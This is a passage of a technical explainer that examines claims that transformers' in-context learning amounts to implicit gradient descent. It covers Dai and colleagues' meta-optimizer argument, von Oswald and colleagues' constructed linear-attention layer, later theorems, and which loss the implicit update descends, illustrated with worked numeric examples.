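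Schlegel and colleagues also improved the retrieval while keeping the fixed matrix, by borrowing update rules from newer forms of linear attention. In one experiment, a version of the delta rule raised the test accuracy of a ten-block network on CIFAR-10 from about 67% to 74% after 2,000 passes, while ordinary weight decay helped only slightly. Another rule, which chooses the matrix that best fits all the stored pairs, is identical to an existing optimizer called FOOF. It gave the best results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

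## The argument that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning

Irie and colleagues applied the identity to layers that gradient descent had actually trained. In December 2022, Dai and colleagues applied it to a language model reading demonstrations, where no training takes place. Their argument has five steps:

1. For the purpose of analysis, one can drop softmax and the constant √d from attention.
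2. Attention then splits into a part that comes from the test input's own tokens and a part that comes from the demonstrations.
3. The demonstrations' part is a sum of outer products, so it acts as an update to the matrix that comes from the test input.
4. The value vectors in this sum play the role of error signals, which makes them "meta-gradients".
5. The model is therefore a "meta-optimizer", which computes gradients in its forward pass and applies them to itself through attention.

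The first step is an approximation, and the next two are algebra. The fourth is an analogy, and the conclusion depends on it.

### Splitting attention in two

Take the film-review prompt and one attention head at the last token, where the model must predict the label. Let X′ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors of the demonstration tokens as they enter the layer, and X the same for the earlier tokens of the test input. Placing the two side by side gives [X′, X]. For the query q, the head computes

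W_V [X′, X] softmax((W_K [X′, X])ᵀ q / √d)

This leaves out the last token's own key and value, which would only add one more column to X. Without softmax and the constant, the expression becomes

W_V [X′, X] [X′, X]ᵀ W_Kᵀ q

The product in the middle multiplies each token's vector by its own transpose and adds up the results. It never mixes two tokens, so it equals X′X′ᵀ + XXᵀ, and the output is

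W_V X Xᵀ W_Kᵀ q + W_V X′ X′ᵀ W_Kᵀ q

Dai and colleagues call the matrix in the first term W_ZSL, for zero-shot learning, which means doing a task without demonstrations. The matrix in the second term is the implicit update, which they call ΔW_ICL. Written with keys and values, the two are

W_ZSL = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ, summed over the tokens of the test input

ΔW_ICL = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, summed over the tokens of the demonstrations

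and the head's output is (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q. Every demonstration token adds an outer product, so the word "Sentence" and the colon after it contribute to the update along with "positive".

The running example has two demonstrations, with keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 2 and −1. Suppose the test input has one earlier token, with key (0, 1) and value 3. The zero-shot matrix is (0, 3), which gives 3 for the query (3, 1). The implicit update is (1, −1), as before, and adds 2. The sum of the two matrices is (1, 2), which gives 5 for the same query.

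With softmax this split would fail, because the demonstrations would also enlarge the denominator that scales the test input's own values. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that they used a relaxed form of attention for a qualitative analysis, and that the mechanism of standard attention "may be more complex". They also mention that they studied only transformers with up to 2.7 billion weights, and only on classification tasks. None of these caveats concerns the step from values to gradients, which would need a justification even in a model with purely linear attention.

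### Initial weights that come from the prompt

In this account, W_ZSL takes the place of W₀, the weights of a layer before training. But W_ZSL is a sum over the test input's tokens, so the "initial weights" are different for each film review, whereas W₀ is fixed before any test input is chosen.

Nothing in the algebra makes W_ZSL the starting point either. In the example, we could equally call (1, −1) the initial weights and (0, 3) the update, and conclude that the test input fine-tunes a model made of demonstrations. The same derivation would work for any text split at any point, whether or not the text contained a task.

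W_ZSL q is also meant to be the head's output without demonstrations, but in a deep model this is true only in the first layer, and even there only if one ignores the change in the tokens' positions. From the second layer on, the test input's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations, which changes both X and q. The demonstrations therefore change the supposed initial weights as well as adding an update to them.

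The dependence of W_ZSL on the test input also conflicts with squared error, the most familiar loss. Suppose that the values 2 and −1 are error signals for this loss, computed at the weights W_ZSL with a learning rate of 1. Each target is then the value plus the output of W_ZSL for that key. For the matrix (0, 3), the outputs for the two keys are 0 and 3, so the targets are 2 and 2. If the test input is replaced with one whose earlier token has the same key but the value 1, the zero-shot matrix becomes (0, 1), the outputs are 0 and 1, and the targets have to be 2 and 0. The second demonstration's target has changed although the demonstration has not. For the target to stay fixed, the error signal would have to change with the starting weights, but the causal mask prevents a demonstration's value from depending on a test input that comes after it.

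### Values as meta-gradients

One can avoid this conflict by choosing a loss whose gradient doesn't depend on the current weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training* that any matrix G added to a layer's weights is a gradient step on some loss. The loss only has to be linear in the weights, with a slope proportional to −G. The implicit update is a gradient step in this sense, but adding a matrix of random numbers would be one too.

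Dai and colleagues' derivation does not specify a loss, and it holds for any W_V. It would apply even to an untrained transformer with random weights, which cannot learn from demonstrations. Reversing the sign of W_V would turn every supposed step down the loss into a step up, and the derivation would still hold.

Ren and Liu (2023) make a similar criticism in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*. They call the comparison "more of a formal resemblance", since it leaves the loss and the training data unspecified. A forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, raises the same problem for the general theory that GPT models perform gradient descent as they read. It asks, among other things, which model is being trained, on which loss, and how GPT could work out that loss from a prompt in ordinary language.

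Later papers have nevertheless built on the result. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) includes it as a lemma called "Linear Attention as Gradient Descent". The proof correctly shows that a gradient step on a linear layer with a differentiable loss can be written as linear attention. But applying the lemma to a language model requires the converse, that linear attention can be written as such a gradient step.

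The analogy could still be true of real models. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text better after it has seen similar examples, and making gradient-like updates through attention would be one way to do that. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some choice of weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent on the demonstrations. The second is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in any model pretrained on ordinary text, for any well-defined task. They attribute the second to Dai and colleagues, which is perhaps a little harsh, since Dai and colleagues write that it is "reasonable to understand" in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. But Dai and colleagues' paper is about off-the-shelf language models, so showing that suitable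 weights exist would not be enough to support its claim.

Even without the analogy, one can make the weaker claim that the model has learned a rule for changing a matrix in response to its input. Pretraining fixes W_K and W_V, which determine how each demonstration changes the linear map that acts on the query. Schmidhuber's slow network similarly learned to program a fast one in 1991. Calling the model a "meta-optimizer" also implies that the rule lowers some error on the demonstrations, which a learned rule need not do.

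### The comparison with fine-tuning

Even if the values were error signals, the implicit update would be a step on the matrix W_ZSL inside a single head. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the transformer itself. To bring the two together, Dai and colleagues considered a restricted kind of fine-tuning that changes only the key and value projections, by ΔW_K and ΔW_V. In the same linear form of attention, a fine-tuned head that receives the test input alone computes

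(W_V + ΔW_V) X Xᵀ (W_K + ΔW_K)ᵀ q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_FT) q

Fine-tuning therefore also adds a matrix to W_ZSL. They go on to list four properties that the two procedures share:

| Shared property | Why in-context learning has it | Why the fine-tuning has it |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform gradient descent | The values count as meta-gradients | Backpropagation computes gradients |
| Both use the same training information | The demonstrations are in the prompt | The researchers trained on the same demonstrations |
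| Both follow the same causal order | Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones | The researchers took one step per example, in the order of the prompt |
| Both act on attention | The demonstrations add keys and values | The researchers changed only the key and value projections |

The last three matches result from how the researchers set up the fine-tuning. They also gave the training examples the same template as the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning typically shuffles the examples, goes through them several times and changes the feed-forward blocks too. Restricting fine-tuning in this way is reasonable in an experiment, because it removes differences that might obscure a deeper similarity, but the properties it guarantees can't count as evidence of that similarity. Sharing the same training information is also a very weak condition. A program that copied the label of the most similar demonstration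 would satisfy it.

Only the first property remains, and using it as evidence is circular. In-context learning counts as gradient descent under this property because the values are meta-gradients, but they are meta-gradients only by analogy.

The two matrices added to W_ZSL also differ in structure. Fine-tuning changes the key-value pairs that come from the test input, while the demonstrations add new pairs and leave the existing ones unchanged. In the example, the test input's one earlier token has key (0, 1) and value 3. If fine-tuning changed the key to (1, 1) and the value to 4, the head's matrix would go from (0, 3) to (4, 4), so ΔW_FT would be (4, 1). The same changes to the projections would generally give a different ΔW_FT for a different test input. If the test input had no earlier tokens, ΔW_FT would be zero no matter how long fine-tuning ran, but the implicit update would still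 be (1, −1).

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, coined the term "strong ICL-GD correspondence" for the hypothesis that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the model itself. They contrast it with research on small models, where the gradient is usually that of a simple function, such as a linear model, and has a short formula. The gradient for a whole transformer is far more complicated, and it depends on later layers, which have not yet run when attention in an earlier layer computes its values. Ren and Liu likewise distinguish training a simple dual model from fine-tuning the original one, and claim only that in-context learning corresponds to training the dual model.

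Dai and colleagues supplemented their derivation by measuring how similarly prompting and fine-tuning changed two pretrained models and by designing a new form of attention based on the analogy.

### Momentum attention

Momentum is a common addition to gradient descent. Each step follows a decaying average of past gradients instead of just the latest one, which often speeds up training. Since Dai and colleagues regarded the values as gradients, they added a decaying average of earlier values to ordinary softmax attention:

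V softmax(Kᵀqₜ / √d) + Σᵢ βᵗ⁻ⁱ vᵢ

The sum runs over the positions i before t, and β is a constant between 0 and 1, so recent values count for more.

They trained two language models from scratch, each with 350 million weights, one with ordinary attention and one with the extra term. On validation texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, was 15.14 with ordinary attention and 15.02 with the extra term. The differences on shorter texts were similar. On six tasks with up to 32 demonstrations, mean accuracy was 51.9% with ordinary attention and 54.7% with the extra term. The gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points on questions about physical common sense to 6.3 on a set of film reviews. But the improvement in perplexity is less than 1%, and with only one model of each kind, it is hard to know how much two training runs would have differed by chance.

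Dai and colleagues took these gains as further support for their theory. For that to work, the extra term would have to follow from the theory, and it does not. Even if a value is an error signal, the gradient is the outer product vᵢ kᵢᵀ, so a decaying average of gradients, applied to the query, would be

Σᵢ βᵗ⁻ⁱ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ qₜ)

The term they added lacks the products of keys and queries, so it is the same for every query. The difference is easy to see in the running example, with just the two demonstrations, at positions 1 and 2, the query at position 3, and β = 0.9:

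| | Query (3, 1) | Query (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the implicit update | 2 | 4 |
| Decaying average of outer products, applied to the query | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| Decaying average of values | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Doubling the query doubles the first two rows, as it would for any weight matrix, but leaves the third unchanged. The extra term behaves like a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output. The derivation has no bias for the values to update, although one could defend the term as a bias update because the gradient for a bias is the output gradient alone, without the input.

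A few months earlier, *Momentum Transformer* (Nguyen, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2022) had added momentum to linear attention in a way that does keep these products. It treated the negative outer product of each key and value as the gradient, and applied momentum to the running matrix. Each pair then contributes to the matrix when it arrives and again, more weakly, at every later step. With β = 0.9 and a step size of 1, the newest pair has a weight of 1, the one before it 1.9, and very old ones nearly 10. Momentum on the implicit update therefore gives older tokens more weight, while Dai and colleagues' term gives more to recent ones. Nguyen and colleagues reported that their model was more accurate than popular linear transformers and trained more efficiently. The two experiments had different baselines, but if opposite weightings can both help, an improvement is weak evidence that attention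 performs gradient descent.

*Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) presents a more recent design that also keeps the comparison of keys and queries. It treats a head's whole output as a gradient step on the token's vector, instead of on a weight matrix, and carries momentum from one layer to the next.

Dai and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for their gains. The extra term strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which earlier research had found helpful in language modelling. That would improve predictions whether or not the values were gradients. Dai and colleagues compared their version only with ordinary attention. A better test would add a third model that averages the outer products with the same decay, since the theory gives no reason to leave out the keys.

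## Small models that learn to take a real gradient step

In Dai and colleagues' argument, the values are error signals only by analogy, but in a much simpler setting they can be actual error signals. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) constructed a linear-attention layer that takes one gradient step on a squared error. When they trained such a layer from random weights, it learned almost the same solution.

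The task is linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden weights, and the label of an input is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. The model receives several inputs with their labels and has to predict the label of one more. Because the weights differ between prompts, the model can't memorize them during training and has to infer them from the demonstrations.

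### A layer built by hand

The construction puts each demonstration into a single token, (x, y), with the label placed below the input. The layer should take a gradient step on the loss

L(W) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

starting from fixed weights W₀. With learning rate η, the step is

ΔW = −(η/n) Σᵢ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Besides the key, query and value matrices, the layer has a projection matrix P, which multiplies the attention output before the residual connection adds it to the token. Von Oswald and colleagues chose these matrices:

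| Matrix | Entries | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| W_K and W_Q | Identity in the block for x, zero elsewhere | Turn (x, y) into (x, 0) |
| W_V | W₀ and −I in the bottom row of blocks, zero elsewhere | Turns (x, y) into (0, W₀x − y) |
| P | η/n times the identity | Multiplies the attention output by η/n |

One can check line by line what happens to a token (xⱼ, yⱼ):

1. Its query is (xⱼ, 0) and the key of demonstration i is (xᵢ, 0), so the score is xᵢᵀxⱼ.
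2. The value of demonstration i is (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), the current prediction minus the target.
3. Attention adds up the values times the scores, which gives (0, Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀxⱼ).
4. Multiplying by η/n turns this into (0, −ΔW xⱼ).
5. The residual connection adds the result to the token, which becomes (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ).

The test token starts as (x, −W₀x) and becomes (x, −(W₀ + ΔW)x). Negating the second component gives the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step. Only the demonstrations supply keys and values, although if W₀ = 0 the test token could supply them too, because its value would be zero.

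In this layer, W_V performs the subtraction that the general attention formula lacks. W_V also contains the starting weights W₀, so they are fixed before the model receives a prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues' W_ZSL changes with the test input.

In the running example, the demonstrations are the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with labels 2 and −1, and the test input is (3, 1). Set W₀ = 0 and η = 2, so that η/n = 1. The two values are then −2 and 1 in the last entry, and the layer changes the three tokens as follows:

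| Token before | Scores | Change in last entry | Token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 1 and 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 and 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | (1, 1, −1) |
| (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 4 | −6 + 4 = −2 | (3, 1, −2) |

The prediction is again 2, but this time the matrix (1, −1) is a gradient step on half the sum of squared errors over the demonstrations. The step reduces this loss from 2.5 to 1. The last entry of each of the first two tokens is now its label minus the prediction from the updated weights.

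The step changes the weights of a small linear model, whereas fine-tuning would change those of the attention layer itself.

When W₀ is zero, the subtraction is also trivial, because each error is just the label. The layer's answer is then (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx), a sum of the labels, each weighted by how well its input matches x. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is also kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that uses no gradients. They consider that description too limited because it fits only a single layer, whereas deeper models can keep reducing the same loss.

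### What training finds

For the main experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used 10 inputs, one output and 10 demonstrations per prompt. They drew the hidden weights from a standard normal distribution and each input uniformly between −1 and 1, with no noise in the labels. Every training step used new prompts, and the loss counted only the error on the test input. They compared the trained model with the constructed layer, which used W₀ = 0 and the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

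The trained and constructed layers reached the same loss. On 10,000 validation tasks, their predictions matched almost perfectly, and so did their sensitivities, meaning how fast the prediction changes with each entry of the test input. Because the prediction is linear in the test input, these sensitivities are the entries of the implicit update.

Two layers can give the same outputs with different weights, so the researchers also compared the weights. Only the products P W_V and W_KᵀW_Q affect the output, and multiplying one by a number while dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this scaling, the trained products visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights also had the same loss.

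The trained layer also matched the gradient step on inputs outside the training range. When the researchers drew inputs from a wider interval, both got worse in the same way, because a learning rate suited to small inputs is too high for large ones. They also tried larger hidden weights and inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, again with very similar results. The shared failures are good evidence that the layer takes a gradient step, since we wouldn't expect a layer that solved the regression some other way to fail on the same inputs.

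Another test applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. After one pass, the tokens hold the unexplained part of each label, so a second pass should act as a second gradient step. Both the trained layer and ordinary gradient descent soon diverged. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 steps.

The running example shows why. With the original step size, half the sum of squared errors goes from 2.5 to 1, then 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 6.5. The first step reduces the error, but the same step size is too large to repeat. Multiplying every step by 0.75 is just enough to make the error fall each time.

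### When inputs and labels are separate tokens

The construction requires each token to contain both an input and its label. In a film-review prompt, the review and the word "positive" are separate tokens. If the running example were split the same way, the input tokens would have values of zero and the label tokens would have keys of zero. Every term of the sum would then be zero, so the constructed layer would return zero for every test input.

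Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single earlier attention layer, linear or softmax, can use position information to copy neighbouring tokens together. They then trained a two-layer model on prompts with alternating inputs and labels. Its loss matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and training took about ten times as long as with joined tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the next token but not on the others. The researchers concluded that the first layer copies and only the second takes the gradient step.

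The researchers used softmax in the first layer because they couldn't get the model to train with linear attention in both layers. In this experiment, an input token could read the label that came after it. A language model with a causal mask would have to copy in the other direction, from the input to the label.

Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, attributes the need for specially arranged inputs to the fact that linear attention always multiplies three versions of the same input matrix. Computing a product of only two parts of that matrix can therefore require adding an identity matrix to the input. Instead of changing the input, Hagiwara adds trainable constants to the keys, queries and values, and uses this extended attention to construct gradient descent for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

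*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction, which takes inputs and labels as separate tokens from the start. It shows that a standard transformer layer, including its feed-forward block, can move, multiply, divide or linearly combine parts of its vectors. A fixed number of layers can chain these operations to take one gradient step on one demonstration. A similar chain can update a ridge regression solution exactly, but it needs much wider vectors, whose size grows as the square of the input dimension.

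Akyürek and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on regression problems with 8 inputs. Without noise, its predictions were much closer to ordinary least squares than to one gradient step or one pass of online steps. This is consistent with the single-layer results, since 16 layers can do far more than one. But the comparison covers only the model's outputs, not its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it is unclear whether training finds the weights in Akyürek and colleagues' construction, while the one they propose is simple enough to compare with trained weights directly.

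### Why one step is the best this layer can do

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that the experimental result is no accident. Their theorem covers a single linear-attention head with joined tokens and no feed-forward block. The inputs and the hidden weights are independent standard normal variables, and the labels include normal noise. Under these assumptions, every setting of the weights that minimizes the expected squared error gives the prediction

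ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ x

for one particular positive η. This is a batch step from zero on squared error.

The best predictor for this task is ridge regression, which involves inverting a matrix computed from the inputs. A linear-attention layer can only multiply and add entries of its tokens, so it cannot compute the inverse and has to approximate the ridge solution. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change their distribution, so the best approximation can't favour any direction. Mahankali and colleagues use this symmetry to show that the best approximation is a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

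The result changes if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Mahankali and colleagues showed that for normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ and hidden weights with covariance Σ⁻¹, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by Σ⁻¹ so that high-variance directions do not dominate. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives a similar result for standard normal hidden weights. In both cases the preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so the layer does not estimate the covariance from the prompt.

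These theorems describe the best weights but don't guarantee that training reaches them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does under idealized conditions. They assumed infinitely many training prompts, labels without noise, normal inputs with the same covariance Λ in every prompt, and standard normal hidden weights. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from small initial weights of a particular form. The loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck, but they showed that it always reaches a global minimum. If the training prompts have n demonstrations and the test prompt has m, the trained layer predicts

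ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (tr(Λ)/n) I

and tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs.

With 10-dimensional standard normal inputs and 10 demonstrations, Γ is 2.1 times the identity, so the optimal layer's expected squared error is about 52% of the error from always answering zero. This is still quite poor compared with least squares, which would recover the hidden weights exactly because 10 noiseless demonstrations are enough to determine 10 weights.

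A longer test prompt would not fully solve the problem. As m grows, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches the hidden weights, but the layer still divides by 2.1, so its predictions approach about 48% of the correct values. The learning rate is a compromise for prompts of 10 demonstrations, and the layer cannot adjust it for longer ones. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that the excess error has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the length of the test prompt, and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the length of the training prompts. The error approaches zero only if both lengths grow.

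The fixed preconditioner also explains the failures outside the training range. If all the inputs in a prompt are twice as large as in training, the layer's prediction is about four times the correct value. Least squares would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues varied the input covariance between training prompts, but a single linear-attention layer still has only one preconditioner. In one case they worked out, its predictions averaged a third of the correct values. Larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture were more accurate after the same kind of training, but still less accurate than least squares when the input variance was nine times as high as in training.

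### Limited data, correlated examples and curved targets

Later theory deals with more realistic data. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated exactly how one linear-attention layer learns from a finite set of training prompts. In their simplified layer, the prediction is linear in the trainable weights, so training is itself a linear regression with one equation per prompt. With D inputs, D(D + 1) weights affect the prediction, or 110 for 10 inputs. With fewer training prompts than weights, the layer can typically fit every prompt without learning a rule that works on new ones.

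Von Oswald and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained on a fixed set of tasks instead of new ones at every step. The layer did not match gradient descent with only 128 tasks, but matched it almost perfectly with more than about 2,000. The figure of 110 does not apply directly to their layer, which has a different set of trainable matrices, but it gives an idea of why 128 tasks might be too few.

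According to *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), if the keys and queries have only M dimensions, the best layer estimates the hidden function only along the M directions in which it varies most between tasks. It shrinks these estimates to allow for noise.

Most of this theory assumes that the demonstrations in a prompt are independent, which is rarely true of text. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, found that a prompt with correlated inputs works like a shorter prompt with independent ones. If the noise in the labels has variance ρ, the effective number of demonstrations is

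n_eff = n (1 + ρ) / (κ + ρ)

Here κ measures the correlation between inputs at different positions. It is 1 if they are independent and higher otherwise. Without noise, 20 demonstrations with κ = 2 are only as useful as 10 independent ones. The formula holds when the correlations are fairly weak and the test input is unrelated to the demonstrations. If the test input is also correlated with them, the error falls, much more with softmax attention than with linear attention.

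Nonlinear labels are a more serious limit. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, studied labels of the form f(wᵀx), where w is the hidden weight vector. They proved that, in the limit of many inputs, one linear-attention layer learns only the linear part of f, and the rest acts as noise. If f is the sine function, for example, the linear part accounts for about 85% of the variance in the labels when wᵀx is standard normal. The remaining 15% sets a minimum error that more training data or more varied tasks cannot remove. If f is the square function, it has no linear part, so the layer learns nothing useful from any number of demonstrations.

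Mahankali and colleagues showed that the best single layer takes a gradient step on linear regression even when random neural networks generate the labels. They suggest this is because the architecture can't use the more complex structure. A feed-forward block can supply the missing nonlinearity. Von Oswald and colleagues placed one before a linear-attention layer and trained the model on sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, using 10 points from each. The model behaved much like a network that computes nonlinear features of the input and then takes one explicit gradient step on its output layer. The step is still on linear regression, but with learned features instead of the raw inputs.

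### Trained for the test

The researchers trained and tested all these models on the same family of tasks. The out-of-range experiments with a single layer changed the scale or distribution of the inputs and weights, but every label was still a linear function of its input. Training directly rewarded the layer for doing regression on its prompt, across a very large number of problems. A single linear-attention layer also has few ways to use the demonstrations, so it could have learned few alternatives to gradient descent.

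The algorithm that a model learns depends on its training tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that for regression prompts the learned rule "depends strongly on the pretraining distribution". The construction proves the first of Shen and colleagues' two hypotheses, that suitable weights exist, and the experiments show that training can find them. But ordinary text does not consist of regression problems with a fixed format and a fresh set of hidden weights each time, so a language model trained on it may learn a different algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn in context.

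## Which loss the implicit step descends

The layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained takes a gradient step on squared error because training put the labels into its values. In other attention layers the values need not contain labels, but one can still write down many losses on which the implicit update is a gradient step. These losses give the same first step but can differ completely after it, so naming one of them tells us little about a layer unless we have an independent reason to choose it.

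### The inner-product loss

Treat the keys as inputs to a linear map W, and measure how well its outputs line up with the values:

L(W) = −Σᵢ vᵢᵀ W kᵢ

This inner-product loss is low when each output W kᵢ is long and points in the same direction as vᵢ. Its derivative with respect to the output on pair i is −vᵢ, so its gradient with respect to W is −Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. A step with learning rate 1 therefore adds Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to W, which is the implicit update. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (Lai, Kang and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention from this loss, one token at a time.

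With this kind of loss, Dherin and colleagues can call any added matrix a gradient step. The loss is linear in W, so its slope is the same everywhere and it has no minimum unless the update is zero. In the running example, with keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 2 and −1, the loss for weights (w₁, w₂) is w₂ − w₁. The weights (1, −1) give −2 and the weights (100, −100) give −200, so the second pair is far better by this measure, although it returns 100 and 0 for the two keys instead of 2 and −1.

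### Why one step cannot identify the loss

Squared error contains the inner-product loss as one of its terms:

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − W kᵢ‖² = ½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² − Σᵢ vᵢᵀ W kᵢ + ½ Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ‖²

The first term on the right is constant, and the last penalizes large outputs. The penalty's gradient is zero at W = 0, so the two losses have the same gradient there. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) therefore describes linear attention as one batch gradient step on squared error, starting from zero with a step size of 1.

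The losses separate at the second step. With a step size of ½ and the query (3, 1), the running example gives:

| Steps | Weights, squared error | Prediction | Weights, inner-product loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.75, −1) | 1.25 | (1, −1) | 2.0 |
| 10 | (1.77, −2.63) | 2.69 | (5, −5) | 10.0 |
| Limit | (2, −3) | 3 | None | Grows without bound |

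After the first step, the weights return 0.5 and 0 for the two keys. A second step on squared error would use the residuals, 1.5 and −1, while a second step on the inner-product loss would add the same matrix again. A single attention layer takes only one step, so its output fits both losses equally well.

Adding half the sum of the squared weights to the inner-product loss gives a third loss, which has its minimum at exactly Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. The matrix produced by one gradient step on either of the other two losses is therefore the final solution of this one.

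Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, requires slightly different values. A classifier with zero weights gives each of C classes probability 1/C, so the error signal is proportional to the label (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere) minus 1/C in every entry. For the film reviews, which have two classes, "positive" would become (½, −½) and "negative" (−½, ½). *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) shows that linear attention can take this gradient step, and reports that layers trained on an artificial classification task use this solution.

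### Is the claim vacuous?

Some readers took von Oswald and colleagues' results as evidence of mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves carry out an optimization. A forum post about the results, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes one commenter, davidad, who took this view, and another, nostalgebraist, who objected, "Calling something like this an optimizer strikes me as vacuous". The objection is that if an optimizer doesn't have to be able to adapt to a different objective, then any program is an optimizer, because one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it already does.

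The inner-product loss is an example of such a function. We construct it from the keys and values the layer has already produced, so it would have been consistent with anything the layer did.

But nostalgebraist also accepts the narrower claim that a layer can implement the gradient step for squared error as one fixed operation, without containing a general gradient descent procedure that has been given squared error as its loss. Suppose we wanted the layer to descend absolute error, Σᵢ |vᵢ − W kᵢ|, instead. With weights starting at zero, the error signals depend only on the signs of the labels, so they are proportional to 1 and −1. A step of size ½ gives the weights (0, −0.5) and the prediction −0.5, whereas squared error gave a prediction of 1.0. No prompt could make von Oswald and colleagues' layer switch to this rule. Even retraining its value matrix would not be enough, since a linear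 projection cannot compute the sign of a number.

So the objection shows that the layer isn't a general-purpose optimizer, but it doesn't refute the claim that the layer computes the squared-error step. That claim could have been false, and almost certainly is for a layer with random weights. But it has limited use in explaining language models if they must first infer from ordinary text what counts as an error.

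### What the values must contain

A claim about the loss is testable only if we choose the training examples and the loss before looking at the values. For the film reviews, the natural choice is the review as the input and its sentiment as the label. For a gradient step on squared error from zero weights, each key must then represent a review and each value must encode its label, up to a common scale. If the step starts from nonzero weights W₀, the value must encode the residual, yᵢ − W₀xᵢ.

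This second requirement is much stricter. Suppose W₀ is (2, 0), which fits the first demonstration perfectly but returns 2 for the second, whose label is −1. The residuals are 0 and −3. With a step size of ½, the two kinds of values lead to very different results:

| | Weights | Half the sum of squared errors | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, 0) | 4.5 | 6 |
| Values carry residuals | (0.5, −1.5) | 1.125 | 0 |
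| Values carry labels | (2.5, −0.5) | 4.625 | 7 |

A layer whose values contain plain labels would increase the squared error here, even though its update is a valid gradient step on the inner-product loss.

The same distinction suggests a test for language models. If values carry residuals, a label the model would have predicted anyway should have little effect, and a surprising one should have a large effect. If values carry the labels themselves, both should have the same effect, other things being equal. Finding out which is true requires measurements on a trained model.

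A model can learn an actual gradient step of this kind without attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a fixed-size state, also learn the squared-error gradient step from zero weights when trained on linear regression.

### Ren and Liu's loss

Ren and Liu, who criticized Dai and colleagues for leaving the loss unspecified, proposed one themselves:

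L = −(1/(ηD)) Σᵢ (W_V xᵢ)ᵀ W φ(W_K xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a demonstration token, η is the learning rate, D is a normalizing constant, and φ is a feature map that extends the result to softmax attention. For linear attention, D is 1 and φ leaves the key unchanged, so this is the inner-product loss divided by η. Dividing by η cancels the learning rate, so one step gives the same matrix for any η.

The formula specifies the training data, but its "labels" are the value vectors W_V xᵢ. Every demonstration token supplies an example, so the loss doesn't require the model to have identified "positive" as the label of a review. The process has been described as self-supervised representation learning, which is a more modest claim than calling it fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

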